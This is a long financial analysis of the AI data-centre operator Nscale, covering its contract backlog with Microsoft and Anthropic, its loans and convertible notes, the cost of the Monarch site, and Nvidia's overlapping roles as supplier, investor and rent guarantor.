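The Anthropic contract would bring in at most $44.6 billion in rent and cost at least $30 billion to build for, leaving at most $14.6 billion for interest, fuel, staff and profit. If Nscale borrowed the full $30 billion at 8% and repaid it evenly over the six years, it would owe $15 billion on average and pay about $7.2 billion in interest. That would leave at most $7.4 billion, or 17% of the rent, before fuel and staff.

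If construction cost $34 billion instead, Nscale would have only about $2.4 billion left after interest, and fuel and staff costs could easily use that up. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because after six years Nscale would still own the building, the power plant and chips that might be worth something. It could rent them to Anthropic again or to another customer. Much of its profit might then come after the contract ends, from rent that no customer has yet agreed to pay.

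## September 2026: What the $103.4 billion contract total contains

At the end of August 2026, customers had signed contracts with Nscale worth up to $103.4 billion, but only $2.6 billion of that was for capacity already in service. The rest depends on chips that Nscale has not yet switched on, mostly in unfinished buildings.

Nscale counts each contract in full from the day the customer signs, and for Microsoft and Anthropic it uses the most they could pay, but the total appears to exclude letters of intent. In August, SiliconANGLE reported that Nscale had $51 billion of contracts and named Microsoft as the main tenant at Monarch, with 1.35 gigawatts. According to The Next Web, Nscale had 831 megawatts running or under contract at the time, which is less than Microsoft's capacity at Monarch alone, so the $51 billion cannot have included Microsoft's letter of intent for that site.

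### How the total doubled in August

| Date | Active, $ billion | Active and contracted, $ billion | Power | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 0.5 | 38 | – | – |
| Early August 2026 | – | About 51 | 831 MW | Nearly 289,000 |
| 31 August 2026 | 2.6 | 103.4 | 1,370 MW | 461,000 |
| November filing | About 6.4 | 105.8 | – | – |

The year-end figures come from EconoTimes. The contract total rose by about $13 billion over the next seven months. Microsoft's April order for Narvik was probably worth $5 billion to $6.5 billion, judging by what Microsoft seems to pay per Vera Rubin chip, and smaller customers probably account for most of the rest of the increase.

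In August the total rose by another $52 billion. Anthropic's contract accounted for $44.6 billion of this, or 85%. The Energy Mag also mentions contracts with other AI developers, which would have to be worth about $7.8 billion to make up the rest.

The power figures support that split. Nscale's active and contracted capacity grew by 539 megawatts during the month, and Anthropic's building accounts for 460 of them. The other 79 megawatts, at $7.8 billion, work out at just under $100 million each. The smaller developers seem to be paying about as much per megawatt as Anthropic, though the $51 billion starting point is too rounded for an exact comparison.

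If those developers also took a proportionate share of the 172,000 chips that Nscale added in August, Anthropic is renting about 147,000 of them and paying about $5.80 per chip per hour, rather than the $4.90 implied if it were renting them all.

The total has grown little since. Dina's figures show that by the November filing, active contracts had risen by more than the total had, so Nscale was putting contracts into service slightly faster than it was signing new ones.

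Microsoft also pulled out of Loughton in October. *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) treated the withdrawal as a threat to the listing. If the August total included about $2.8 billion for Loughton and Nscale has since removed that amount, new contracts in the autumn must have been worth about $5.2 billion.

### Two customers, 85% of the total

Rijo puts the Microsoft and Anthropic contracts at up to $88.4 billion together, which leaves about $15 billion for all of Nscale's other customers.

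| Customer | Contract value, $ billion | Share of total | Share without Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44.6 | 43% | – |
| Microsoft | 43.8 | 42% | 74% |
| All others | About 15 | 15% | 26% |
| **Total** | **103.4** | **100%** | **58.8 = 100%** |

Anthropic can leave if Nscale misses its financing deadline. Without Anthropic, the total is $58.8 billion, only about 15% more than in early August.

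Adding Anthropic as a customer has made Nscale less dependent on Microsoft, which accounted for about 86% of the total in early August. But the two customers are linked, because Microsoft has invested in Anthropic and sells it cloud computing. Both also rent chips because they expect demand for AI to keep growing. If that demand weakened, both would have less reason to renew with Nscale or tolerate its delays.

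If every site were open at once, the contracts would bring in roughly $18.1 billion a year, including $7.4 billion from Anthropic. The other contracts' share, about $10.7 billion, would still be 16 times what Nscale earned in the third quarter of 2026, annualized.

### Why the accounting measure is smaller

Nscale's remaining performance obligations are reportedly about $56 billion, though this figure is less well documented than the contract total. If it is correct, about $47 billion of the contract total is not counted in remaining performance obligations.

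American accounting rules exclude more than optional years. A company also leaves out payments that depend on uncertain events, unless it is unlikely to have to reverse the revenue later. If a contract gives the customer control of particular machines, the company may have to treat it as a lease and report the future rent separately. A large exclusion therefore does not prove that the revenue is doubtful.

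The Anthropic contract is the most likely explanation for the gap, which is close to the contract's value. If the $56 billion dates from 30 June, when the accounts in the prospectus end, Anthropic had not yet signed. But the figure would then be higher than the $51 billion Nscale was showing investors in early August, although the accounting measure is normally the lower one. If the figure dates from the end of August, Nscale may have left Anthropic out because of the conditions attached to its contract. Either way, the accounting measure is probably a better guide to what Nscale would have if Anthropic left than to its business as a whole.

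### The Figure AI contract

One of Nscale's smaller customers is Figure AI, a Californian company that develops humanoid robots. Nscale is reportedly taking a stake in Figure as well as renting computing power to it, so some of the rent Figure pays could have come from Nscale.

If Nscale paid a customer $200 million for shares, and the customer agreed to rent $200 million of computing power, Nscale's contract total would rise by $200 million. Nscale would get its cash back over the life of the contract, but it would also have to pay for the chips and electricity, and its only gain would be the shares. If the shares became worthless, Nscale would have provided the computing power for nothing.

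Accounting rules limit how much a company can inflate its revenue this way. If the shares in the example were worth only $150 million when Nscale bought them, it would normally have to treat the extra $50 million as a discount to the customer and book $150 million of revenue. Nscale could also accept shares in place of rent and book revenue equal to their value when the contract began. But it would receive no cash, and it can't pay interest or electricity bills with shares in a private company.

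A contract like this can still be genuine. Robot developers need a lot of computing power to train their models, and a stake lets Nscale share in the gains if Figure succeeds. Other investors put more than $1 billion into Figure in 2025, at a valuation of $39 billion. But Figure is a young company that depends on raising more money, so its promise to pay rent for several years is much weaker than Microsoft's. If Figure failed, Nscale would lose both a tenant and an investment.

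Figure's contract has a limited direct effect on the total, since it has to fit within the $15 billion from customers other than Microsoft and Anthropic. Even a third of that would be about 5% of the total. A lender would probably give such a contract little weight, and an investor who wants a cautious estimate could leave it out.

### What is running

At the end of August, about 25,000 of Nscale's 461,000 chips (about 5%) were running, and the company still had about 436,000 to install. The 461,000 total includes the chips already running, although accounts differ on this.

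The share of power in use is less certain. Microsoft's first order at Sines needs about 1.6 kilowatts per chip, while the average across all of Nscale's active and contracted capacity is about 3 kilowatts. At those rates, 25,000 chips would use 40 to 75 megawatts, or 3% to 5% of the 1,370 megawatts.

Most of the remaining capacity is at a few large sites. *AI Data Centre Company Nscale Publicly Files for a US IPO* (Yang, 2026) reports that Nscale describes its main sites, in Norway, Portugal, Texas and West Virginia, as "hyperscale AI hubs" with at least 200 megawatts each. Narvik, Sines, the Texas site and Anthropic's building at Monarch account for about 1,150 megawatts, roughly five-sixths of all capacity running or under contract. A serious problem at any one of them would therefore delay a large part of Nscale's revenue, however many customers it signed.

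### What a year's delay would do

A delay does not change the contract total unless a customer leaves, but it can greatly reduce early revenue. The estimates below assume that the sites already running bring in $1.6 billion a year, Texas and Narvik open in mid-2027, and Anthropic's building is in full service from January 2028. The second row assumes that each of these three unfinished projects opens a year later.

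| Estimated revenue, $ billion | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished sites open on time | 3.8 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Unfinished sites open a year late | 1.6 | 3.8 | 13.4 |

Over 2027 and 2028, Nscale would earn $5.4 billion instead of $17.2 billion, a fall of more than two-thirds. Neither row reaches $18.1 billion a year, mainly because both leave out Microsoft's second order at Sines and smaller contracts with no announced start date.

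If Microsoft's contracts have fixed end dates, Nscale would permanently lose about $4.4 billion of the missing rent at Texas and Narvik. It should collect most of the rest later.

Nscale would also owe interest during a delay. If it had already borrowed the full $30 billion for Anthropic's building at 8%, a one-year delay would add $2.4 billion in interest, about a third of the most it could have left from that contract after paying for construction and interest.

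### Whether unbuilt data centres weaken the case

The Information acknowledges that Nscale has grown quickly and has a large backlog, but calls it a "puny" and relatively new competitor whose unbuilt data centres weaken its case for a $35 billion valuation. The capacity figures support this criticism, because they show that investors in the IPO would be paying mostly for sites Nscale has never operated.

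The usual defence of a large gap between promised and working capacity is that a neocloud has to sign customers first, because lenders want to see who will pay before they finance chips. City AM reports that operators across the industry borrow from private lenders to pay for GPU clusters tied to long-term contracts. A neocloud that built first could be left with billions of dollars' worth of ageing chips and no customers. Such a gap is therefore normal for a company as young as Nscale, and in some ways safer than building first.

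That reply works better for Microsoft's contracts than for Anthropic's. Lenders have already committed money to Narvik and to Nscale's campus in Ward County, Texas, so Microsoft's signature did help Nscale borrow. Anthropic's contract is worth more than all of Microsoft's orders together, but lenders had not committed money to its project by November. Anthropic signed only in August, so they may need more time to assess a $30 billion project. Until they commit, Nscale cannot pay for the building that 43% of the contract total depends on.

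## 2026: How Nscale pays for chips and data centres

Between February and September 2026, Nscale arranged five loans worth up to $6.14 billion and sold $3.36 billion of convertible notes, which turn into shares when it lists. The total of $9.5 billion is almost three times what shareholders had put into the company since its founding, but less than a third of what Nscale needs for Anthropic's building.

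### The loans and notes

| Date in 2026 | Financing | Maximum, $ million | Lenders or arrangers | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Delayed-draw loan for clusters in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK | 1,400 | Funds managed by PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx, with others | GPUs |
| 11 May | Project loan for Narvik | 790 | ABN AMRO, DNB, Nordea, SEB, Export Finance Norway | Secured on the project |
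| 7 July | Revolving credit facility | 900 | Twelve banks | Not disclosed |
| 31 August | Delayed-draw loan for Ward County, Texas | 1,850 | JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs (arrangers) | Senior secured |
| 31 August | Delayed-draw loan for Madison, North Carolina | 1,200 | JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs (arrangers) | Senior secured |
| 25 September | Convertible notes | 3,360 | Third Point (lead), Nvidia, Apollo, Citadel and others | None |
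| | **Total** | **9,500** | | |

Nscale did not announce an interest rate for any of the loans. The Next Web's *Nscale secures $790m financing for Narvik AI data centre* (2026) notes that the company also did not disclose the length or conditions of the Narvik loan. Outsiders therefore can't calculate what Nscale's debt costs, which investors in the IPO would want to know.

The February loan came mostly from private investment funds. The infrastructure investor Stonepeak and the fund manager Neuberger also took part, according to *Latham Advises on Nscale's US$1.4 Billion GPU Financing* (2026), a notice from the lenders' law firm, Latham & Watkins. The Narvik loan consists of a $725 million term loan, which Nscale repays on a schedule, and $65 million it can borrow and repay as needed, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale's US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing*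 (2026).

The July facility works like a large overdraft that Nscale can use for any part of its expansion. Payne said it showed "real institutional confidence" in the company (Nscale, 2026). But at least six of the twelve banks, including JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, were also hired to sell Nscale's shares. Banks often lend to a company when they hope to earn fees from its IPO, so the facility is weaker evidence of confidence than a loan from a lender with nothing else to gain. Nscale did not disclose when the facility expires or what secures it, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $900 Million Credit Line to Fund AI Data Center Expansion* (2026).

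On 15 September Nscale agreed to issue $2.1 billion of unsecured notes to investors and another $1 billion of notes or non-voting shares to Nvidia, according to Yang. Together these make up the $3.1 billion in the first public prospectus. On 25 September Nscale (2026) announced a total of $3.36 billion, so investors had added about $260 million. The final amount was still $140 million less than Nscale had reportedly wanted, according to *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (Stanciuc, 2026).

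### How a project loan works

The borrower of the Texas loan is Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV, LLC, rather than Nscale Limited. An SPV, or "special purpose vehicle", is a company that exists to carry out one project. In a deal like this, it typically owns the chips, collects the customer's rent and owes the debt, so lenders can judge the project by its customer and equipment and give less weight to losses elsewhere in the group.

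Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) write in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that a neocloud has to bring together capital, data centres and signed customers. Lenders usually want to see the customer and the site before they lend. They also want the neocloud to spend some of its own money first, so that it bears the first losses if the project fails.

Suppose a project company needs $1 billion of chips for a customer that has signed for five years at $300 million a year. Nscale puts in $250 million. The lenders then pay the other $750 million in stages as the equipment arrives. Once the customer accepts the cluster, it pays rent into an account that the lenders control.

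In the first year, the company spends $40 million of the rent on electricity and staff, $60 million on interest at 8%, and $150 million on repaying the loan. The remaining $50 million goes to Nscale. Interest falls as the company repays the loan, and over five years Nscale receives $370 million for the $250 million it put in, plus whatever the used chips are worth.

If the customer leaves after two years, Nscale has received only $112 million and the project still owes $450 million. The lenders can take the chips and sell them or rent them to someone else. They normally can't claim against the group's other sites unless the parent has guaranteed the loan, and Nscale's announcement of the Texas loan mentions no guarantee. This protects the rest of the group from one bad project. It also means that each project's lenders are paid from its earnings before Nscale's shareholders and noteholders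 are.

Nscale's accounts are consistent with the rule that a borrower pays first. By the end of June it had signed the February and Narvik loans, together worth $2.19 billion, but its total debt was only $137.4 million. Many of its 25,000 chips were earning revenue by then, so Nscale must have bought most of them with shareholders' money or on credit from suppliers.

### What the project loans cover

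Dividing each loan by the power of the site it finances shows that the loans pay for different things.

| Project | Power | Loan, $ million per MW |
|---|---|---|
| Narvik | 108 MW | 7.3 |
| Ward County | About 275 MW | 6.7 |
| Madison | Up to 40 MW | 30.0 |

The Madison loan covers chips, networking and alterations to an existing site. At $30 million per megawatt, it could pay for most of the project. Nscale has not named a main customer there, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers*. But the loan's investment-grade rating would be surprising without a financially strong customer, so Nscale has probably signed one and kept the name private. Nscale also lists 99 megawatts of power from the utility Duke Energy at Madison. If the loan has to pay for equipment to use all 99 megawatts, it comes to only about $12 million per megawatt.

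The Narvik loan is for developing the data centre and, at $7.3 million per megawatt, is too small to fill it with chips. The lenders may add another $790 million, known as an accordion, for a 115-megawatt expansion that would bring the site close to its planned 230 megawatts, but they have not committed this money.

Nscale said the Texas loan, of up to $1.85 billion, would mainly fund GB300 and Vera Rubin chips and the equipment around them. This supports the earlier inference that Microsoft switched part of its Texas order to the newer generation. But the loan would cover less than a quarter of the cost of equipping 275 megawatts, which is about $8.3 billion at Madison's $30 million per megawatt. Deutscher gives $1.85 billion as the cost of the Texas data centre, but that matches the maximum loan, so it is probably the loan and not the full cost.

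Either the Texas loan finances only the first stage, or Nscale expects to pay for the rest with its own money, more borrowing or advance payments from Microsoft. It may also use these sources to pay for Narvik's chips, except any the February loan covers, and for Microsoft's second order at Sines. Chips for about 700 megawatts at these three sites would cost roughly $21 billion at the Madison rate. This crude estimate suggests that Nscale also has a lot of money left to raise for Microsoft's orders.

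### How the convertible notes turn into shares

The notes convert into ordinary shares when the listing completes, except that Nvidia receives non-voting ones. Noteholders pay less per share than IPO buyers. The reported discount is a "double-digit" percentage, and the conversion price stops rising above a valuation of $30 billion, according to Stanciuc.

The exact discount is not public, so the example below uses 15%. It also assumes that Nscale has one billion shares before the notes convert, that the whole $3.36 billion converts, and that the notes earn no interest. The valuation covers only the existing shares, and the noteholders' stake is measured before Nscale sells new shares in the IPO.

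| | Valued at $20 billion | Valued at $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| IPO price per share | $20.00 | $40.00 |
| Noteholders' price per share | $17.00 | $25.50 |
| Shares noteholders receive | 198 million | 132 million |
| Value of those shares at the IPO price | $3.95 billion | $5.27 billion |
| Noteholders' gain | $0.59 billion | $1.91 billion |
| Noteholders' stake | 16.5% | 11.6% |

At a $20 billion valuation, noteholders get the 15% discount. At $40 billion, they pay what they would have paid at $30 billion, which makes their discount 36%. The discount further dilutes existing shareholders, such as Payne, Aker and the staff. A 10% stake before conversion would shrink to 8.3% at the $20 billion valuation and 8.8% at $40 billion, compared with 8.6% and 9.2% if noteholders paid the full IPO price.

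The notes do not dilute IPO buyers in the same way, because the notes convert into shares at the IPO. But buyers need to include those shares when they calculate the company's total value. In the example, at $20 a share, the existing shares and the converted notes are together worth almost $24 billion.

Channel Insider's *Nscale Seeks $3.5B in Pre-IPO Funding With Nvidia in Talks* describes the terms slightly differently, as a discount with a valuation cap of up to $30 billion. Under an ordinary cap, noteholders pay the lower of the discounted IPO price and the undiscounted price at the cap. At a $40 billion valuation, they would pay $30 a share and gain $1.12 billion.

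Stanciuc remarks that nobody has explained what it means for Nscale to seek a $35 billion valuation when the conversion price is capped at a $30 billion valuation. By Stanciuc's description of the terms, the gap favours the noteholders, who would pay $25.50 for a $35 share. By Channel Insider's description, the cap would make no difference at a 15% discount, because the discounted price of $29.75 would be just below it.

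Noteholders make a paper profit at any IPO price because they pay less for their shares than new buyers do. They could still lose money if the shares fell far enough during the 180-day ban on selling, which presumably applies to them too.

### Why the debt is $5.52 billion

In its November amendment, Nscale estimated that it had $5.52 billion of debt on 30 September, according to EconoTimes. That is about $4 billion less than the $9.5 billion it had arranged to borrow, because loans count as debt only once they are drawn.

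| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| All loans and notes | 9.50 |
| Nvidia's later payment, due on 16 November | −1.00 |
| Loans not yet drawn (estimate) | −2.98 |
| **Debt on 30 September** | **5.52** |

This assumes that investors had paid for the other $2.36 billion of notes by the end of September. The remaining debt is then $3.16 billion, just over half of what the lenders had agreed to provide. The February, Narvik and July loans total $3.09 billion, so Nscale had either drawn nearly all of them or begun drawing the two loans it closed on 31 August.

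Two details could change the estimate. Nscale already owed $78.9 million at the end of 2025, before it signed any of these loans, and may have other small debts. It may also record the notes at their current value rather than their face value. With a 15% discount, notes with a face value of $2.36 billion would be worth about $2.78 billion in shares, and in that case Nscale would have drawn only about $2.7 billion of its loans.

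A successful listing would remove the notes from Nscale's debt without the company having to repay them. The postponement therefore leaves Nscale with more debt than it had planned for the end of 2026, just as it needs to borrow for Monarch.

### The $30 billion for Anthropic

Nscale still has to raise at least $30 billion for Anthropic's building in West Virginia. It presumably can't spend the loans for the Texas, North Carolina and Narvik sites on that building.

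| Source of money | $ billion | Committed? | Available for Monarch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash on 30 September | 3.6 | Yes | Partly; some may belong to other projects |
| Nvidia's later payment | 1.0 | Yes | Probably |
| July credit facility | Up to 0.9 | Yes | Only what Nscale has not drawn |
| Other undrawn loans (estimate) | At least 2.1 | Yes | No |
| Narvik accordion | Up to 0.8 | No | No |
| IPO | Up to 3.0 | No | Yes |

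Nscale could put at most about $5.5 billion of committed money into Monarch, or 18% of the minimum cost. The actual amount is lower because the same money also has to cover Nscale's operating losses and its share of the other sites.

A $3 billion IPO could greatly increase how much Nscale can borrow towards the $30 billion it needs. If lenders paid for 75% of the project, as in the example above, Nscale would have to provide $7.5 billion. Its $5.5 billion wouldn't be enough, but the IPO would raise that to $8.5 billion. The listing would also turn the notes into equity, which would make Nscale a safer borrower. People familiar with the plans told reporters that an IPO would bring in money from shares and also give Nscale access to more kinds of debt, according to East Money's *Nscale Reportedly Delays IPO to Next Year, Putting Anthropic Contract Financing to the Test* (2026).

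Nscale is not obliged to spend the proceeds this way. According to Rijo, the prospectus describes their use as "general corporate purposes", which covers data centres, technology and day-to-day costs.

Nscale will also have to compete for lenders. Large technology companies used to pay for most AI data centres from their own cash flow, but Oracle, then Meta and now Google have started to borrow, according to Nishball and colleagues, who expect AI debt to exceed $7 trillion by 2029. Lenders that want to finance AI can therefore choose borrowers with large profits, and will want better terms from a company that has never built anything on Monarch's scale.

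Estimates of Monarch's cost also vary. The total is roughly $71 billion in the planning documents that TNW cites, including $47 billion for chips. In August, Data Centre Review reported a planned investment of only "more than $20 billion", which may exclude chips, since everything else comes to $24 billion. If the $71 billion covers the first three buildings, the average is about $51 million per megawatt, compared with at least $65 million for Anthropic's. The difference may be because the first building's cost includes much of the shared power plant, or because chips have become more expensive since Nscale drew up the plans.

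### How long the building takes to pay for itself

Each megawatt of Anthropic's building costs at least $65.2 million and brings in up to $16.2 million a year. Even with no other costs, Nscale would need at least four years to recover the outlay.

Interest makes this longer. Suppose Nscale borrows the whole amount at 8%, Anthropic pays the full rent at the end of each year, and Nscale uses all of it to repay the lenders.

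| Year | Rent, $ million per MW | Interest at 8% | Still owed at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 5.2 | 54.3 |
| 2 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 42.5 |
| 3 | 16.2 | 3.4 | 29.7 |
| 4 | 16.2 | 2.4 | 15.9 |
| 5 | 16.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 16.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Nscale would clear the debt early in the sixth and last year of the contract. It would have about $6.9 billion left for the whole building, slightly less than in the earlier estimate because this one assumes it repays the lenders only once a year.

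Repayment would take 4.8 years at 6% interest and 5.4 years at 10%. A cost overrun would have a larger effect. If the building cost $34 billion, repayment at 8% would take 5.9 years.

Nscale could not send all the rent to lenders, because it has to pay its running costs as they come due. It will also provide part of the $30 billion itself, which reduces the interest but leaves its shareholders waiting for their money. The calculation ignores that the chips age. Judging by the planning documents, chips make up about two-thirds of the campus's cost, and Anthropic's would be six years old when the contract ended.

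### The November warning

In November Nscale told investors that it would need additional financing in 2027, according to East Money. It had previously said that its existing resources were enough for at least 12 months. Dina quotes the amended prospectus: "We will require additional capital to fund our business and support our growth."

The warning came after Nscale had raised $2.36 billion from the notes, with another $1 billion on the way. Nscale had more money in November than when it first filed, so either its expected spending must have grown or more of it must have fallen within the next 12 months. The second explanation fits Monarch's schedule. The 12 months from mid-September ended before Anthropic's capacity was due to start, but the 12 months from mid-November run into late 2027, when Nscale should be receiving and paying for large numbers of chips. *Nscale braucht laut Prospekt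 für 2027 weitere Finanzierung* (Dobler, 2026) discusses the warning together with Nscale's orders for Anthropic, which also points to Monarch.

The warning concerns construction more than running costs, since Nscale's cash would cover its operating losses for more than three years at the 2026 rate. Its chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, has nevertheless slowed hiring until the IPO is complete to save money, according to people cited by East Money. This will do little to fund Monarch, since saving $100 million a year would provide only about 0.3% of the required $30 billion each year.

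Payne has said that Nscale can stay private. This is compatible with the warning, because private investors and banks can also supply the money. They provided about $11 billion in 2026, counting the loans, the notes and the new money in the Series C. But Nscale now needs almost three times that amount for one building, and Anthropic can leave if the money does not arrive by the agreed deadline. The investors who bought the notes also expected a listing. If Nscale stayed private for long, it would probably have to repay them or offer them new terms while asking other investors for much more money.

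## 2025 and 2026: Nvidia as supplier, shareholder and lender

Nvidia sells Nscale nearly all of its chips, owns more than 5% of the company, and agreed to provide $2 billion of the $3.36 billion Nscale raised in convertible notes in September 2026. It also guarantees some of Nscale's rent in Texas. Critics call such arrangements circular because some of the supplier's money comes back to it as sales. Nvidia's money would pay for about 6% of the chips Nscale still has to buy, but it is a much larger share of the capital that lets Nscale borrow for the rest.

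### Chip supply

Nscale first used GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's closest rival, according to GMT8 Press' *Nscale Rises Rapidly to Prominence in AI Infrastructure*. It has since switched almost completely to Nvidia. Microsoft's orders and the Anthropic contract are all for Nvidia GPUs, so Nscale probably can't turn to AMD without the customer's consent if Nvidia delivers late or raises its prices.

At the end of August 2026 Nscale had about 436,000 chips left to install. About 366,000 of them were probably Vera Rubin chips, with 194,000 under contract early in the month and 172,000 added later. The planning documents for Monarch imply that the chips in Anthropic's building will cost about $16 billion, and a more recent estimate of the building's cost implies about $20 billion. At those prices, roughly $100,000 to $125,000 a chip, Nscale still has $40 billion to $50 billion of chips to buy. Most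 of that would go to Nvidia, although server makers such as Dell take a share.

Even so, Nscale is a modest customer for Nvidia, which reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion in its latest quarter.

According to Yang, the prospectus lists Nscale's heavy dependence on Nvidia for GPUs as a risk. Nvidia owns part of Nscale, but Nscale told investors in the November amendment that Nvidia does not have to "give us priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access to new products", according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Dina.

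Priority could matter a great deal in late 2027. According to The Energy Mag, Microsoft's second order at Sines, for more than 66,000 Vera Rubin chips, is due to begin then, as is Anthropic's contract. Nscale will need more than 200,000 Vera Rubin chips for these two customers, and a late delivery could cause it to miss one of Anthropic's milestones.

Higher chip prices would also hurt Nscale, because it has already agreed its rents. If the chips for Anthropic's building cost 10% more than planned, Nscale would lose about a quarter of the roughly $7 billion it could have left from that contract after construction and interest.

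The Wall Street Journal linked Nscale's November funding warning to a significant increase in its short-term spending forecasts, according to a summary in Stock Analysis' *Nscale Stock* (2026). Much of that increase is probably for chips.

### Shares and notes

Nvidia invested £500 million ($674 million) in Nscale's equity in September 2025, according to Caproasia's *UK AI Infrastructure Startup Nscale Receives $674 Million (£500 Million) Equity Investment*. Nvidia took part in the Series B that month, the SAFE in October and the Series C in March 2026. The £500 million may cover more than one of these rounds.

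The prospectus lists Nvidia among the holders of more than 5% of Nscale, along with Aker, Sandton Capital Partners and a trust connected with Payne. The size of Nvidia's stake depends on when it invested. An investment of $674 million would have bought about 22% of Nscale at the price Aker paid in the Series B, but less than 5% at the March valuation.

According to Yang, part of the stake came from warrants, or rights to buy shares at a set price, that Nscale issued to Nvidia in the Series B. If Nscale recorded the warrants as a liability, increases in their value would help to explain its large accounting losses. A right to buy 5% of the company for almost nothing would have gained about $575 million in value between the Series B and the Series C.

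Nscale's first public filing mentioned only $1 billion of notes for Nvidia, payable on 16 November. The amendment put Nvidia's commitment at $2 billion, according to Dina, so Nvidia presumably also bought some of the first $2.36 billion of notes.

In early September Nscale wanted about $2 billion from Nvidia and up to $1.5 billion from a group led by the investment firm Third Point, according to TNW. Nvidia agreed to the full amount, while the other investors provided $1.36 billion, $140 million short of the maximum. The round is weaker evidence of outside confidence than its size suggests, because about 60% of the money came from a company that sells to Nscale.

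Under the assumptions in the earlier conversion example, Nvidia's notes would convert into 7% to 10% of Nscale. With its existing shares, Nvidia would own at least 11% before Nscale sold any stock in the IPO. None of those shares would carry voting rights, which may help Nvidia assure competition authorities, and the rival cloud companies that buy its chips, that it does not run Nscale. Nvidia would still have considerable influence as the main supplier and the largest known buyer of the notes.

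### The rent guarantee in Texas

Ionic Digital, which owns the Texas site, expects to collect about $1.95 billion in rent from Nscale over ten and a half years. Nvidia guarantees up to $860.3 million of the rent for the first five years, and Nscale's parent company guarantees the later payments, according to The Energy Mag, which cites Ionic's SEC filing. At the average rent of about $186 million a year, Nvidia's guarantee covers nearly all of what Nscale will owe in those five years.

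A landlord leasing its whole site to a company as young as Nscale has good reason to want a stronger guarantor. The guarantee costs Nvidia nothing unless Nscale stops paying, and it secures a building for Microsoft's 104,000 chips. Even at $50,000 each, the earlier estimate for older models and the equipment around them, the chips would cost $5.2 billion, about six times the guarantee.

Nvidia has been in talks to guarantee the value of Anthropic's building at Monarch. Guaranteeing even a quarter of the $30 billion cost would expose Nvidia to $7.5 billion, nearly three times the cash it has committed to Nscale so far.

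### Following one dollar

Suppose Nvidia buys $1 of notes and Nscale puts the money into a new data centre. Lenders provide three-quarters of the cost, as in the earlier loan example, and chips take up about two-thirds of the budget, as in the planning documents for Monarch.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nvidia buys notes | $1.00 |
| Lenders add a loan secured on the project | $3.00 |
| Nscale pays for the building, power and cooling | $1.35 |
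| Nscale pays for chips | $2.65 |
| Nvidia's profit on the chips, if production costs take 30% of the price | $1.85 |

Nvidia books the sale when it delivers the chips, but the lenders have to wait for the customer to pay rent. If the customer leaves early and the notes become worthless, Nvidia is still 85 cents ahead, while the lenders may have to sell used chips to recover what they can.

Nscale's GPU-backed loan of February 2026 works in much the same way. The resale value of the GPUs securing it depends partly on Nvidia, because each new generation of its chips makes older ones less attractive.

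The example overstates what Nvidia gains from the arrangement. Some of the money that investors give Nscale covers salaries and operating losses, which buys no chips and attracts no loans. While chips are scarce, Nvidia could probably have sold the same ones to another customer. If so, the dollar it put into Nscale added nothing to its sales, and it had some other reason for taking a risk on Nscale's notes.

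Nvidia probably supports companies like Nscale partly because they buy almost exclusively from it, while Google and other large cloud companies design their own competing AI chips.

### The charge and Nvidia's reply

Critics of circular financing say that a supplier creates some of the demand it reports. Investors see rising sales and conclude that customers want more chips, when some of those customers could not have paid without the supplier's help. Around 2000, makers of telephone equipment such as Lucent lent money to young network operators that bought their products. When the operators failed, the manufacturers lost both the loans and the customers. Forkast describes Nvidia's dual role as the structural tension in Nscale's model.

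Nvidia answered this criticism in a November 2025 memo to Wall Street analysts. It said that it does not rely on financing its customers to increase revenue and that its investments are small compared with its sales. It added that the companies it backs get most of their capital and revenue from sources other than Nvidia.

The reply is convincing as far as the scale of Nvidia's own business is concerned. The notes it bought and its reported equity investment in Nscale total about $2.7 billion, roughly two days' revenue at its latest quarterly rate. If Nvidia had knowingly overpaid for the notes to support chip sales, it would normally have to deduct the excess from its revenue, as Nscale would with Figure. Third Point and others bought notes in the same round, which suggests the price was reasonable.

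Nvidia's money is a large sum for Nscale, though. Since its seed round, Nscale has arranged about $12.8 billion in shares, notes and loans. If Caproasia's figure is right, Nvidia accounts for about a fifth of that total and about 40% of the $6.7 billion raised in shares and unsecured notes. Loans make up nearly half of the total, and Nscale could obtain most of them only because it had other money to put in first. Nscale raises most of its money elsewhere, but it might have raised much less without Nvidia.

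### Who pays in the end

The charge of inflated demand is hard to apply to Microsoft, which accounts for 42% of Nscale's contract total. Microsoft can pay its rent from its own profits and does not need Nvidia's money.

Anthropic, with 43%, is a less clear case. Nvidia said in November 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so some of Nvidia's money could reach Nscale as rent and return to Nvidia as a chip order. But $10 billion is less than a quarter of the Nscale contract, about 2% of everything Anthropic has arranged to buy, and an eighth of what it raised in its IPO. Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude are direct evidence of unmet demand now, but a poor guide to demand in 2033, when the contract will be near its end.

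Figure AI comes closest to the critics' description. It has made an initial commitment of $3.5 billion, according to Stock Analysis. Nscale is taking a stake in Figure, and Nvidia has also invested in it. Nvidia's money could therefore pass through one or both companies before being spent on chips, but Figure's commitment is only about 3% of Nscale's contract total.

Nvidia's support therefore affects who builds the data centres more than it affects demand for them. If Nscale disappeared, Microsoft and Anthropic would look for the same capacity elsewhere, and Nvidia would probably sell most of the chips to other buyers. With Nvidia's help, a company with little capital or building experience can take on the work, and the company's lenders share the risk.

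### Nvidia's other neoclouds

Nvidia has made similar deals with several of Nscale's competitors.

| Company | Nvidia's investment | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale | $674 million in equity (2025); $2 billion of notes (2026) | Guarantee of up to $860.3 million in rent |
| CoreWeave | $2 billion of shares (January 2026), added to an earlier stake | Promise to buy unsold capacity until April 2032, initially worth $6.3 billion |
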